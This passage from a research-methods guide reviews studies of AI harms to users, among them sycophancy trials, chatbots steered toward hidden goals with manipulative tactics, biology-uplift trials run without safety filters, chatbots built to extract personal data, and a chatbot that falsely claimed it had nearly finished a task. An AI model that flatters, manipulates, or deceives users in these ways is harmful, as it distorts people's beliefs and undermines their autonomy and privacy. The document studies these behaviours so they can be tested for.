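| To other people | A user learns to do something dangerous | A study can show a change in what users can or intend to do, but not the harm that follows |

For rare harms, records from deployed systems are usually better evidence than a trial, and the section on choosing other evidence covers these records.

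### Immediate harm

Medical advice suits this kind of trial, because doctors can establish the right answer in advance. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom descriptions of patients, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants imagined they were the patient at home, chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each of the ten cases, and four others had drawn up lists of relevant conditions.

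The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, which for most meant an internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the cases directly to the models, and had other language models play the patient.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
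|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Language models playing the patient | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group compared with people using the models | Better (1.76 times the odds) | No clear difference |

The models did not help people choose the right action, and people who used them were worse at naming a relevant condition. Choosing the right action matters more to a patient's health than naming the condition, so the harm is limited. The trial also can't rule out a small effect on people's choice of action, because with 600 responses per group, a comparison of one model with the control group has a margin of error of roughly six percentage points.

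The transcripts help explain why models that nearly always named a relevant condition on their own were of so little use to people. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out important symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. People also failed to pick out the good suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which about a third were correct, and the conditions people finally listed were correct only slightly more often.

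Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One received advice from the model to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room. A participant could hardly have noticed the difference, since neither saw the other's conversation and the second had no obvious reason to doubt the advice.

Tests without real people would have missed the problem. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on medical exam questions about the same conditions, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the case right. Simulated patients did better than real people, and how well they did on each case was only weakly related to how well people did. For naming conditions, there was no relationship.

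The models in the trial date from 2024, and newer ones have more medical knowledge. But the 2024 models could already name a relevant condition nearly every time, so more knowledge alone might not make much difference, though asking better questions might. A developer who says its new model has closed the gap should show this in a new trial with people, because exam scores did not reveal the gap.

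### The same advice to different people

An average can hide opposite effects on different people, as in the audit of X. For example, a chatbot might suggest ibuprofen for back pain, which is fine for most people but can be dangerous for someone with kidney disease.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how much a safety rating depends on knowing who will receive the advice. They put common questions about health and money to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented users with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, chronic illness and isolation. A judge then rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once without any information about the user and once with the user's profile.

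The answers scored about 5, or safe, when rated without a user profile. The same answers scored about 3, or somewhat unsafe, when rated with the profile of a highly vulnerable user, and 5 or 6 for users with low vulnerability.

Real users might mention their circumstances and get better advice, so the researchers added up to five facts about the user to each question. One version used the facts that people said they would be most likely to mention, and the other used the facts that professionals considered most relevant to safety. Neither version fully closed the gap.

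This is weaker evidence than a trial, because nobody in the study acted on the advice or came to harm. The judge was also a language model, OpenAI's o3, and the researchers did not formally check its ratings against those of human experts. It may give a lower score simply because a profile contains worrying details, such as debt and chronic illness, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But regardless of how accurate the judge is, whether advice is safe often depends on facts that the question leaves out.

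Researchers running a trial should record any circumstances that could make the advice dangerous for a participant, and recruit enough people in those circumstances to analyse them separately. Expert raters also need to know whom the advice is for. A vendor that reports that doctors rated its answers as safe should say what the doctors knew about the patients.

### Delayed harm

Some harms take weeks or years to develop. Many people now talk to chatbots for company, and critics worry that this will make them dependent and leave them less time for friends. A single session can't show whether this happens.

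In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, saw other people less and depended on it more emotionally, even after the researchers accounted for their starting scores.

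Participants chose how long to talk to the chatbot, so the trial can't show that longer use made people lonelier. Someone whose marriage was breaking down that month might have become lonelier and therefore talked to the chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether chatbot use caused the slight fall in average loneliness over the four weeks. The researchers acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain the fall.

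Even the comparison between voice and text is less secure than it looks. For the same amount of daily use, people assigned to either voice were slightly less dependent than people assigned to text. But being assigned a voice also made people talk for longer, so comparing people with equal use can mean comparing an unusually keen text user with an average voice user. Comparing everyone by assigned version, as the trial guidelines recommend, avoids this problem.

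In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomized the behaviour they suspected of causing harm. They altered the internal activity of a language model to produce five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to build a relationship. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

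In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people assigned to the relationship-seeking versions were an average of 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. They also said they intended more strongly to seek AI companionship in future.

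Over a month, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern the researchers regard as a sign of dependency. They estimate that using a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one adds about four percentage points to that share, or one extra person in every 23. The pattern is based on changes in participants' ratings and isn't a diagnosis of addiction.

The versions made no measurable difference to participants' emotional or social health. For emotional health, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.05 standard deviations worse to 0.05 better, so the trial rules out all but a very small average difference after four weeks. This is good evidence against rapid, widespread harm from the warmer versions, and also evidence against a benefit, which matters for companies that advertise companionship as good for people.

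Attachment was highest with a moderately relationship-seeking version and lower with the most extreme one. A study that compared only the two extremes would have underestimated the effect. A more extreme violation doesn't always have a larger effect, which is another reason for researchers to make a planted violation resemble the one they are worried about.

Neither trial randomly assigned people to use a chatbot or go without one, and neither lasted long enough to show what happens after a year. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, for an average of 12 months. People who kept up a more intense or personal relationship with the chatbots had slightly lower well-being at the end, and spending less time with others in person statistically accounted for most of this association.

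The researchers describe this as consistent with chatbots displacing human company, but it is equally consistent with unhappy people withdrawing from their friends and turning to chatbots, because the second survey measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being at the same time. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered it, and those who dropped out may have fared better or worse than those who stayed. The evidence on delayed harm therefore consists of a year-long study that can't establish what caused the lower well-being it found, and month-long trials that found attachment but no loss of well-being.

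### Harm that users welcome

Language models tend to agree with users and praise them too much, which researchers call sycophancy. This harm is hard to find by asking people, because they like the agreement and praise.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom users of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either supported or criticised that person's behaviour. In the third, 800 participants talked to a chatbot about a quarrel from their own lives, and the chatbot either supported or criticised their behaviour.

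| After discussing a real quarrel | Flattering chatbot compared with critical one |
|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 10% lower |
| Rating of the quality of the replies | 9% higher |
| Willingness to use the chatbot again | 13% higher |

A company that relied on satisfaction scores would have chosen the flattering chatbot, which made people less willing to apologise. Participants also trusted this chatbot more and often called it "objective" or "fair". In the experiments with imagined quarrels, telling participants that the reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not reduce its influence, so disclosing this would probably not solve the problem.

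The researchers can fairly be criticised for assuming what counts as harm in the third experiment, because nobody knew who was to blame for the real quarrels. If a participant was in the right, a chatbot that persuaded her to apologise didn't help her. The criticism is weaker for the other two experiments, where the forum's users had reached a clear verdict, though they may have been wrong. The experiments also had no neutral chatbot, because people tended to take neutral replies as support. They therefore can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism.

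An experiment with a known right answer avoids the dispute about harm. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 557 people used an AI to help them work out a hidden rule about numbers. Suppose the rule is "any three rising numbers" and someone guesses "even numbers rising by two". If the AI offers only examples that fit her guess, such as 8, 10, 12, each one makes her more confident, though none could have shown her she was wrong. An ordinary language model made people less likely to discover the rule and more confident in their guesses, about as much as one the researchers had told to be sycophantic. An AI can therefore mislead people without saying anything false, so checking its statements for accuracy would not reveal this.

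Political opinions show a similar pattern. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) report three experiments with 3,285 people. Short conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that disagreed had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbots and considered them unbiased, but thought the chatbots that disagreed were highly biased. A survey that asked users to report biased chatbots would mostly have identified the ones that disagreed with them.

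The researchers traced people's enjoyment to the validation and their changed views to a one-sided choice of facts. A developer could remove the validation, see enjoyment fall and conclude that the problem was fixed, even though the chatbot still selected facts that suited the user. Tests of a fix should therefore measure changes in people's judgments.

Flattery remains common in current models. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models, including several released in September 2026, on 969 messages that were real or adapted from real ones. The best model, Grok-4.7, broke the researchers' rules against behaviors such as flattery and posing as a substitute for friends in 13.8% of checks, compared with 67.3% for its predecessor, Grok-3. The researchers chose messages that tend to provoke these failures, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower. This kind of test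 is practical to repeat for every new model, but it only measures how often a model flatters. To learn how flattery affects people, researchers still need studies with participants.

### Harm to other people

In the experiments on flattery, researchers recorded what participants intended to do but did not include the other person in the quarrel, who might never get an apology. That person's side therefore remained unknown. The researchers could have recruited both people, but this is impossible when the potential victims are strangers, as they are if someone uses an AI to plan an attack.

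For these cases, researchers measure how much access to AI improves people's ability to do something dangerous. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend comparing at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as a search engine, the AI alone, and people with the AI. They summarise the result as a ratio,

*U* = performance with AI / performance without AI

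A ratio of 1 means that the AI adds nothing. The comparison with ordinary tools is essential because an AI that repeats what anyone can find online may add very little danger, even though its answers sound alarming.

The ratio should always appear with the two rates behind it. *U* is 5 whether AI raises the success rate from 0.1% to 0.5% or from 10% to 50%. The choice of figure also affects how large a difference seems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that beginners with access to language models were "4.16 times more accurate" on computer-based biology tasks than beginners with only the internet. That number is a ratio of odds. The share of correct answers was about 5% for beginners with only the internet and over 17% for those with language models, which is roughly three and a half times as high but still means that most answers were wrong.

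Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use a harmless stand-in, such as a laboratory procedure that requires some of the same skills. A stand-in can show that AI helps beginners with those skills, but not that they would complete the dangerous task, which may also require rare materials, months of patience or a skill that the stand-in left out. Poor performance on the stand-in doesn't prove safety either, since a determined person may try much harder than a paid volunteer.

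Vaccaro and colleagues propose testing whether performance on one safe task predicts performance on other, similar tasks. This would be better than choosing a stand-in task only because it looks plausible. But researchers would still have to assume that the results carry over from safe tasks to the dangerous one, because they can't ethically run the experiment that would check it.

The conditions of the trial also determine what it shows. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes an eight-week trial in which beginners worked in a real laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. The researchers blocked email and messaging to prevent outside help, and ran the models without the filters that normally screen dangerous requests. The trial therefore tests what the models could contribute if someone got past the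 filters. A company shouldn't cite such a trial as evidence about how well its filters work or about the product it sells with them.

Missing a real danger would be worse here than raising a false alarm. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, instead of the usual 80%. This takes about two-thirds more participants, by the formula given earlier.

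### What researchers may not do to participants

Researchers are not allowed to inflict the serious harm they want to measure. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, traces this limit to the Belmont Report, an American statement of research ethics under which researchers should do no harm and keep possible harms small compared with the benefits. Independent committees usually check that a study meets these standards before it begins. Only about a quarter of the papers with human participants at two large AI conferences between 2021 and 2023 reported such a review, although others may have had one without reporting it.

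All of the trials above involve a milder substitute for the harm in question. Bean and colleagues used invented patients, so participants felt none of the fear or urgency of a real emergency. Real patients might describe their symptoms more carefully because more is at stake, or less carefully because they are in pain. In an earlier version of their paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they had people recall fairly minor quarrels to limit distress. Kirk and colleagues rightly monitored participants' welfare throughout the month, but a lonely teenager who talks to a chatbot at night has no such protection.

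When a study substitutes minor situations or healthy people for serious cases, finding harm is more informative than finding none. If flattery makes people less willing to apologise after a minor quarrel, that is a reason to worry about major ones, though it doesn't show how large the effect would be. If a monitored month does healthy adults no harm, that is very little evidence about people in a crisis, whom most researchers would exclude or refer for help. A company that reports finding no harm should therefore say whom it excluded and when the researchers would have stepped in.

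The same limit applies to planted violations. Researchers can plant wrong advice about an invented patient if they correct it before participants leave, because a participant might otherwise remember it when ill. They shouldn't plant it in a service that real patients use. Bean and colleagues suggest moving to more realistic conditions only after a system has succeeded with invented cases, much as drug developers test for safety in a few people before treating many.

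Researchers have more freedom when they try to reduce a harm that already exists. They can't ethically make people dependent on a chatbot for a year, but they could recruit people who already use one heavily and offer a randomly chosen half of them help to cut down. If that half became less lonely than the other, that would be evidence that heavy use had been doing harm. The attention itself might have cheered them up, so the researchers could give the other half equal attention, for example by helping them sleep better.

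## Testing autonomy: influence that people do not notice

People act autonomously when they decide by their own reasoning and values, whether or not they decide well. If an adviser tricks a client into buying a fund that later doubles in value, the client is richer, but the adviser made the decision. A test for harm and benefit would not detect this loss of autonomy.

Someone who complains that an AI undermines autonomy may mean that users feel pushed, that the AI changes what they believe or do, or that it influences them by illegitimate means. Any of these can happen without the others. A chatbot that keeps reminding a user of a deadline she set herself may feel pushy without changing her mind. A doctor who shows a smoker a scan of his lungs may legitimately change his behaviour. A salesman who lies to a customer wrongs her even if she buys nothing.

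| Violation statement | Test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The system makes users feel that they have lost control | Ask them | Visible to participants |
| The system shifts users' opinions or actions towards a goal they don't know about | Randomly assign people to the system or an alternative, and compare the groups | Visible only in the study's data |
| The system influences users by deceiving them or by playing on fear or guilt | Examine the conversations and the system's instructions | Participants notice some of it, but a hidden goal may show only in the maker's records |

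### Feeling in control

Many people feel that AI gives them more control over their lives. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed and observed 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who used chatbots every day. One business owner, whom they call Rhonda, asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It told her several times that it had nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she felt that AI had taken her from 60% of her potential to over 80%.

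Rhonda may be right, since she also credited AI with helping her leave a religious cult. But her feeling doesn't establish that she makes more of her own decisions, and Beacock and colleagues warn that such gains may not become lasting abilities. They recruited only daily users, which excluded anyone who had given up chatbots because they felt controlled by them.

People can also object to a chatbot's manner without noticing its goals. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults talked for a month to a chatbot called Day, which had a hidden goal for each conversation. Participants sometimes felt pushed when Day kept asking about the same subject, and felt that it was taking over when it said it was bored and changed the topic. They learned about the goals only when the researchers revealed them in interviews at the end, which left some feeling empowered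 and others disenchanted.

### Writing assistants that change the writer's mind

Researchers have to compare groups to find influence that people don't notice. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The others used an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly instructed one group's assistant to argue that social media is good for society and the other group's to argue that it is bad.

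People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the assistant that opposed it had a similar effect in the other direction. Some of this was laziness, since the effect was largest among people who wrote quickly. But people who spent four to six minutes writing five sentences also shifted towards their assistant's view, and on average participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions.

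The assistant also affected what people said they believed. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the positive assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The effects were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation in each direction, and the researchers didn't test how long they lasted.

Only 10% of participants noticed that the suggestions were one-sided when the assistant agreed with them, and 30% when it disagreed. About a third of those it agreed with and a fifth of those it disagreed with thought it had inspired or changed their argument. These groups are approximate, because the researchers asked people only afterwards what they had believed beforehand, and the assistant had shifted those answers too. Still, so few people noticed the bias that a company can't rely on users to report it, especially users who share it.

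Later experiments by some of the same researchers found a similar effect on more divisive subjects, including the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, more than 2,500 people took part. Those who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale. People who accepted none of the suggestions also shifted. About three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

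Mor Naaman, who worked on both projects, told Scientific American that people's attitudes shifted even when the team warned them about the bias before the task or told them about it afterwards. A vendor therefore can't assume that a disclaimer protects users' autonomy. It has to test whether people who see it shift less than people who don't.

Some warnings do reduce an AI's influence. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT, which tried to persuade them of the view most economists hold. Some had first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, and ChatGPT was less persuasive when people perceived this bias. The warning may have worked because people can resist an open argument from a political opponent more easily than a phrase that appears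 while they are writing. But it did not clearly make anyone more autonomous. The researchers had told ChatGPT to stay truthful, so the warning may have led people to dismiss good arguments because of who seemed to be making them.

### Google DeepMind's study of manipulation

A change of opinion is not in itself a violation of autonomy, because people also change their minds for good reasons. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to measure illegitimate influence as well. They define rational persuasion as influence that has an open goal and offers facts and reasons the other person can assess. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

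Manipulation can do two kinds of harm. Process harm is the wrong done by the method of influence, and by this definition every attempt involves it, even a failed one. Outcome harm is the damage done when an attempt succeeds and the new belief or action is bad for the person.

The researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 people, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the United Kingdom, the United States and India). Participants gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and gave their opinion again. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

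- Explicit steering: participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.
- Non-explicit steering: the model had the same kind of hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
- Control: participants read information cards that also favoured one side.

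Participants could then act on their final opinion. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. In the finance studies, where they had divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, they could ask to see a financial adviser and stake bonus money on their choice. In the health studies, where they had compared two food supplements, they could ask for a health adviser's opinion and give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

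Akbulut and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, where a ratio of 1 means that the model did no better than the cards. In the finance studies, 713 people in the explicit condition staked bonus money and 431 did not, which gives odds of 1.65. In the control group, 531 did and 489 did not, which gives odds of 1.09. The odds ratio is 1.65 divided by 1.09, or about 1.52, although the share of people who staked money was only 10 percentage points higher in the explicit condition (62%) than in the control group (52%).

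| Outcome | Steering | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion became much stronger | Explicit | 1.46 | 4.76 | 1.04* |
| | Non-explicit | 1.39 | 3.53 | 0.73 |
| Opinion changed sides | Explicit | 2.10 | 3.44 | 1.42 |
| | Non-explicit | 1.83 | 3.05 | 0.79* |
| Signed a petition or asked for advice | Explicit | 1.34 | 1.20* | 1.07* |
| | Non-explicit | 1.25 | 1.16* | 1.05* |
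| Committed money | Explicit | 1.25* | 1.52 | 1.16* |
| | Non-explicit | 1.25* | 1.38 | 1.02* |

\* The 95% confidence interval includes 1.

The model clearly changed opinions on policy and finance, but it had less effect on what people did. King (2026) writes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, her announcement of the study, that the AI was least effective on health. This is true relative to the cards, but the cards' own effect varied greatly by topic. Among people whose opinions could have grown stronger, the cards strengthened the opinions of 17% in finance, 47% in policy and 58% in health. With explicit steering, the shares were 49%, 56% and 59%. On this measure, finance has by far the largest odds ratio, mainly because the finance cards did so little, even though it has the lowest share of people whose opinions grew stronger.

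Finance had the highest share of people who changed sides under explicit steering, at 65%, so the cards do not explain all of the difference between subjects. But a regulator who compares odds ratios across subjects should ask what the underlying percentages were and what the control group saw.

Results also differed between participants in India and those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a company can't assume that results from American users will hold for Indian users.

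### Counting manipulation and measuring its success

To measure process harm, the researchers counted uses of eight tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and pressure to conform. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering.

Because the model still had a hidden goal, the second figure doesn't measure how often it manipulates people in ordinary use. The researchers also ran conversations with simulated participants, telling the model only to help the person decide. The rate in those conversations was 1.9%, compared with 22.3% for non-explicit steering.

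The counts came from another language model, which agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples but with human judgements on only 57% of a set made up mostly of difficult cases. The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is large enough that the rates probably differ, but their exact values are uncertain.

Using more tactics did not reliably lead to more success. Responses with tactics were over three times as common under explicit steering as under non-explicit steering, yet about 49% of the people who could have changed sides on policy did so under explicit steering, compared with 46% under non-explicit steering. People changed their minds more often in conversations that contained attacks on an outside group or attempts to make them doubt their sources, and less often in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt. No tactic was clearly associated with what people did.

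These associations don't show which tactics work. The model may have used guilt when someone was already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped a little. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign the tactics the model uses.

A more basic limit is that the measure of success cannot distinguish manipulation from persuasion by evidence. Suppose two people both move from 40 to 75 in their support for replacing farm subsidies with cash payments. One was convinced by evidence that middlemen steal the subsidies, and the other gave in to guilt. The study would record the same change for both. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their measure "persuasive efficacy", not manipulative efficacy.

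It would help to add another comparison group that talks to a chatbot that states its goal openly and uses only accurate evidence. If the manipulative chatbot changed more minds than the honest one, that would be evidence that manipulation works. The non-explicit condition is close to this, but its chatbot hides its goal, which doesn't meet the researchers' own definition of rational persuasion.

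Participants' ratings could not have replaced any of these measures. On policy, both versions of the chatbot argued for one side, yet people rated how "balanced and objective" it was at 3.50 out of 5 under explicit steering and 3.70 under non-explicit steering. On health, they rated the version instructed to manipulate as slightly more balanced than the other.

### Why the researchers misled participants

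A study of hidden influence, like a disclosure study, has to withhold the truth until the end, because participants who knew it would be wary. The researchers told some participants that they were testing an investment platform or a health service. The campaign groups, funds and supplements did not exist, and nobody's bonus was invested. An ethics committee within Google DeepMind, chaired by independent academics, supervised the work. At the end, participants watched a video and read a text that explained the truth, and had to pass a quiz on them.

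Misleading people in a study of autonomy is uncomfortable, but using real supplements or real savings would have been worse. But because the funds were invented, neither was the wrong choice, so the study measured whether people changed their minds, not whether the change harmed them. The researchers also prevented participants in the policy studies from leaving the browser window, so that they couldn't discover that the campaign groups were fictitious. This also kept them from looking things up, which is an ordinary defence against manipulation. People might be harder to influence at home, or easier if they trust a chatbot they have used for months.

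### What records of real conversations add

Researchers can avoid these artificial conditions by studying conversations people have already had with an AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They rated each conversation's risk of distorting the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions on a scale from none to severe. They also looked for signs that users had adopted a false belief or acted against their own values.

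| Risk | Example of a severe case | Severe cases | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms that colleagues are conspiring against the user | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted value judgements | Claude repeatedly rules on who is a bad person, and the user accepts it | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Distorted actions | Claude makes the user's personal decisions and writes the messages to carry them out | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

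The last column can exceed the one before it because it also includes moderate-risk cases. The rates for severe cases come from Anthropic's summary of the research, and the earlier calculation of how many sessions a study needs used the first and last of them. The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

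Usually, users asked Claude what to do, whether they were right or what to write, and then accepted the answer, without Claude pursuing a goal of its own. Sycophancy was the most common way beliefs became distorted. Asking for advice doesn't by itself reduce anyone's autonomy, and Sharma and colleagues say that deferring to someone can be appropriate. Most of their figures therefore describe the risk of losing autonomy rather than actual losses.

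In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk were rated positively more often than average. Positive ratings were less common than average when users appeared to have acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't really theirs. Some of these users had sent messages that Claude drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me".

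The method partly explains this reversal, because the researchers often identified these cases by users' expressions of regret, and people who regret something tend to rate it badly. Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs are a more informative exception. They still gave more positive ratings than average, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. A company that looked for harm only in its worst-rated conversations would miss these users.

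Records of real conversations include people in crisis, whom most trials exclude, and events too rare to find in a trial. Even in a study the size of Google DeepMind's, researchers would expect to see only one or two conversations with a severe risk of distorted actions if each participant had one ordinary conversation. The records also show people asking about their own marriages and illnesses rather than invented supplements.

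However, the records can't show what a user would have believed without Claude. Someone who already suspected her colleagues might have become just as certain by talking to a friend. The researchers also saw each conversation separately, so they missed anyone who acted on Claude's advice without mentioning it in that conversation. A trial can provide this missing evidence but is worse at finding where people hand over their judgement, so it makes sense to use the records to find those situations and then run a trial on them.

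### When the influence changes a person's values

Suppose a woman who has always put her friends before her career talks to an AI companion every evening for a year. It praises her ambition and shows little interest in her friends. By the end, she cares mainly about her career and is glad of the change. She has lost something important by her old values, but has grown up by her new ones.

A trial could detect the change by randomly assigning people to different companions and measuring their values over the year. But asking her would not settle whether the companion had violated her autonomy, because the influence has changed the values she would use to judge it. The researchers would still have to decide that themselves. Sharma and colleagues found no signs of adopted value judgements in their main sample, but they note that their method depends on users recognising that something went wrong.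 They compare the problem to people who lose themselves in a relationship and realise it only years later.

One reply is that she is autonomous if she endorses her new values on reflection. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt developed an influential view of this kind, on which people act freely when they are moved by desires they want to be moved by. This standard respects her opinion of her own life, and researchers can test whether she meets it by asking her. One objection is that a thorough manipulator would change what she endorses along with what she wants.

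Other philosophers, such as John Christman, reply that the history of a value matters. On this view, her new values are her own only if she would not have resisted the process that produced them if she had known about it. Researchers can get some evidence by showing her how the companion influenced her, much as Yun and colleagues revealed Day's goals. But she would then be judging the process after it had already changed her. Researchers could instead ask her in advance which kinds of influence she would accept, but people can't foresee everything that might change them, and their earlier values also came from an upbringing they didn't choose.

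A tester could instead judge every change by the person's earlier values. This protects the person from a companion that gradually replaces those values, but it also rules out changes that most people would welcome, such as giving up a prejudice after hearing good arguments. Alternatively, a tester could say that some values, such as friendship, are better for people than others. Somebody would then have to choose those values, and a company or regulator that did so would be making the kind of decision that autonomy is supposed to leave to the individual.

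The idea of process harm makes it unnecessary to choose between her old and new values. If the companion lied about her friends, it wronged her whether or not she is happier now. This is probably the most useful approach for testing, because auditors can look for lies, threats and hidden goals in conversations and instructions. They still need an account of which methods are illegitimate, and gradual influence may use none of the obvious ones. For example, a companion could ask about work every evening and never about friends, without lying.

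Later endorsement therefore doesn't establish whether someone's values changed through honest discussion or manipulation. Suppose 90% of people whose values change after honest discussion later endorse the change, as do 85% of those whose values change after manipulation. A researcher could then infer almost nothing from a person's endorsement about which of the two happened. Regret is better evidence that something went wrong, though people also regret decisions that were entirely their own.

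Researchers can make the woman's endorsement more informative by having her stop using the companion for a month, showing her its instructions and the conversations that influenced her, and letting her hear the case for her old values before asking what she thinks. If she rejects the change, they have good reason to think the companion interfered with her autonomy. If she still approves, one observer may conclude that she has made up her own mind and another that the manipulation was complete. These observers could agree on every fact in the study's records, so a larger or longer study would not resolve their disagreement.

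A company that sells AI companions can still make a narrower claim that can be checked, such as "The companion does not try to reduce the time users spend with friends, and has no goals hidden from users". A trial can test whether users see their friends less, and an auditor can examine the companion's instructions and training. If users' values shift anyway, the company should report the shift and not present users' approval as proof that it respected their autonomy.

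## Testing privacy: what happens to data after the session

A woman who talks to an AI companion every evening for a year leaves a detailed record of her private life. Her privacy depends on what the companion leads her to reveal, whether she understands what the company will do with it, and what the company actually does. Researchers can test the first two with participants, but the third mostly happens on computers that participants don't see.

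| Violation statement | Test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot draws out personal information that its task does not require | Randomly assign people to this chatbot or an ordinary one, and count what they reveal | Participants notice blunt questions, but friendly ones are visible only in the study's data |
| Users have false beliefs about what the company does with their chats | Ask them, and compare their answers with the truth | Visible only in the study's data, if the researchers know the truth |
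| The company keeps, sells or trains on chats that it promised to delete | Inspect its systems, and look for the data in its models | Hidden, unless the data resurfaces where someone can see it |

### What chatbots lead people to reveal

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) reports a randomized trial in which 502 people each chatted with one of 12 chatbots. The chatbots combined three language models with four sets of instructions. The ordinary version had no instruction to collect personal details, and the direct version openly asked for them. The "user-benefit" version answered the person's question before asking, and the "reciprocal" version also offered sympathy and stories about other people's similar experiences. Participants learned the purpose of the study only at the end, when they could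 withdraw their data.

Software then counted the personal details in each conversation. People told the ordinary chatbot almost nothing about themselves. They revealed the most to the direct and user-benefit versions, and the reciprocal version came in between. King's College London's *AI chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* reports that malicious chatbots got people to reveal up to 12.5 times more. The ratio is large partly because the ordinary chatbot's figure is so low. The details people gave most often were their age, hobbies and country, and the software counted a hobby the same as an illness. Someone testing a product should decide beforehand which details the product's task requires, and count only the others as a possible violation.

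Participants expressed discomfort in 33.6% of conversations with the direct version and 19% of those with the user-benefit version. One participant wrote, "I felt like I was being interrogated". Nobody reported discomfort with the reciprocal version. People trusted it about as much as the ordinary chatbot, although they told it significantly more.

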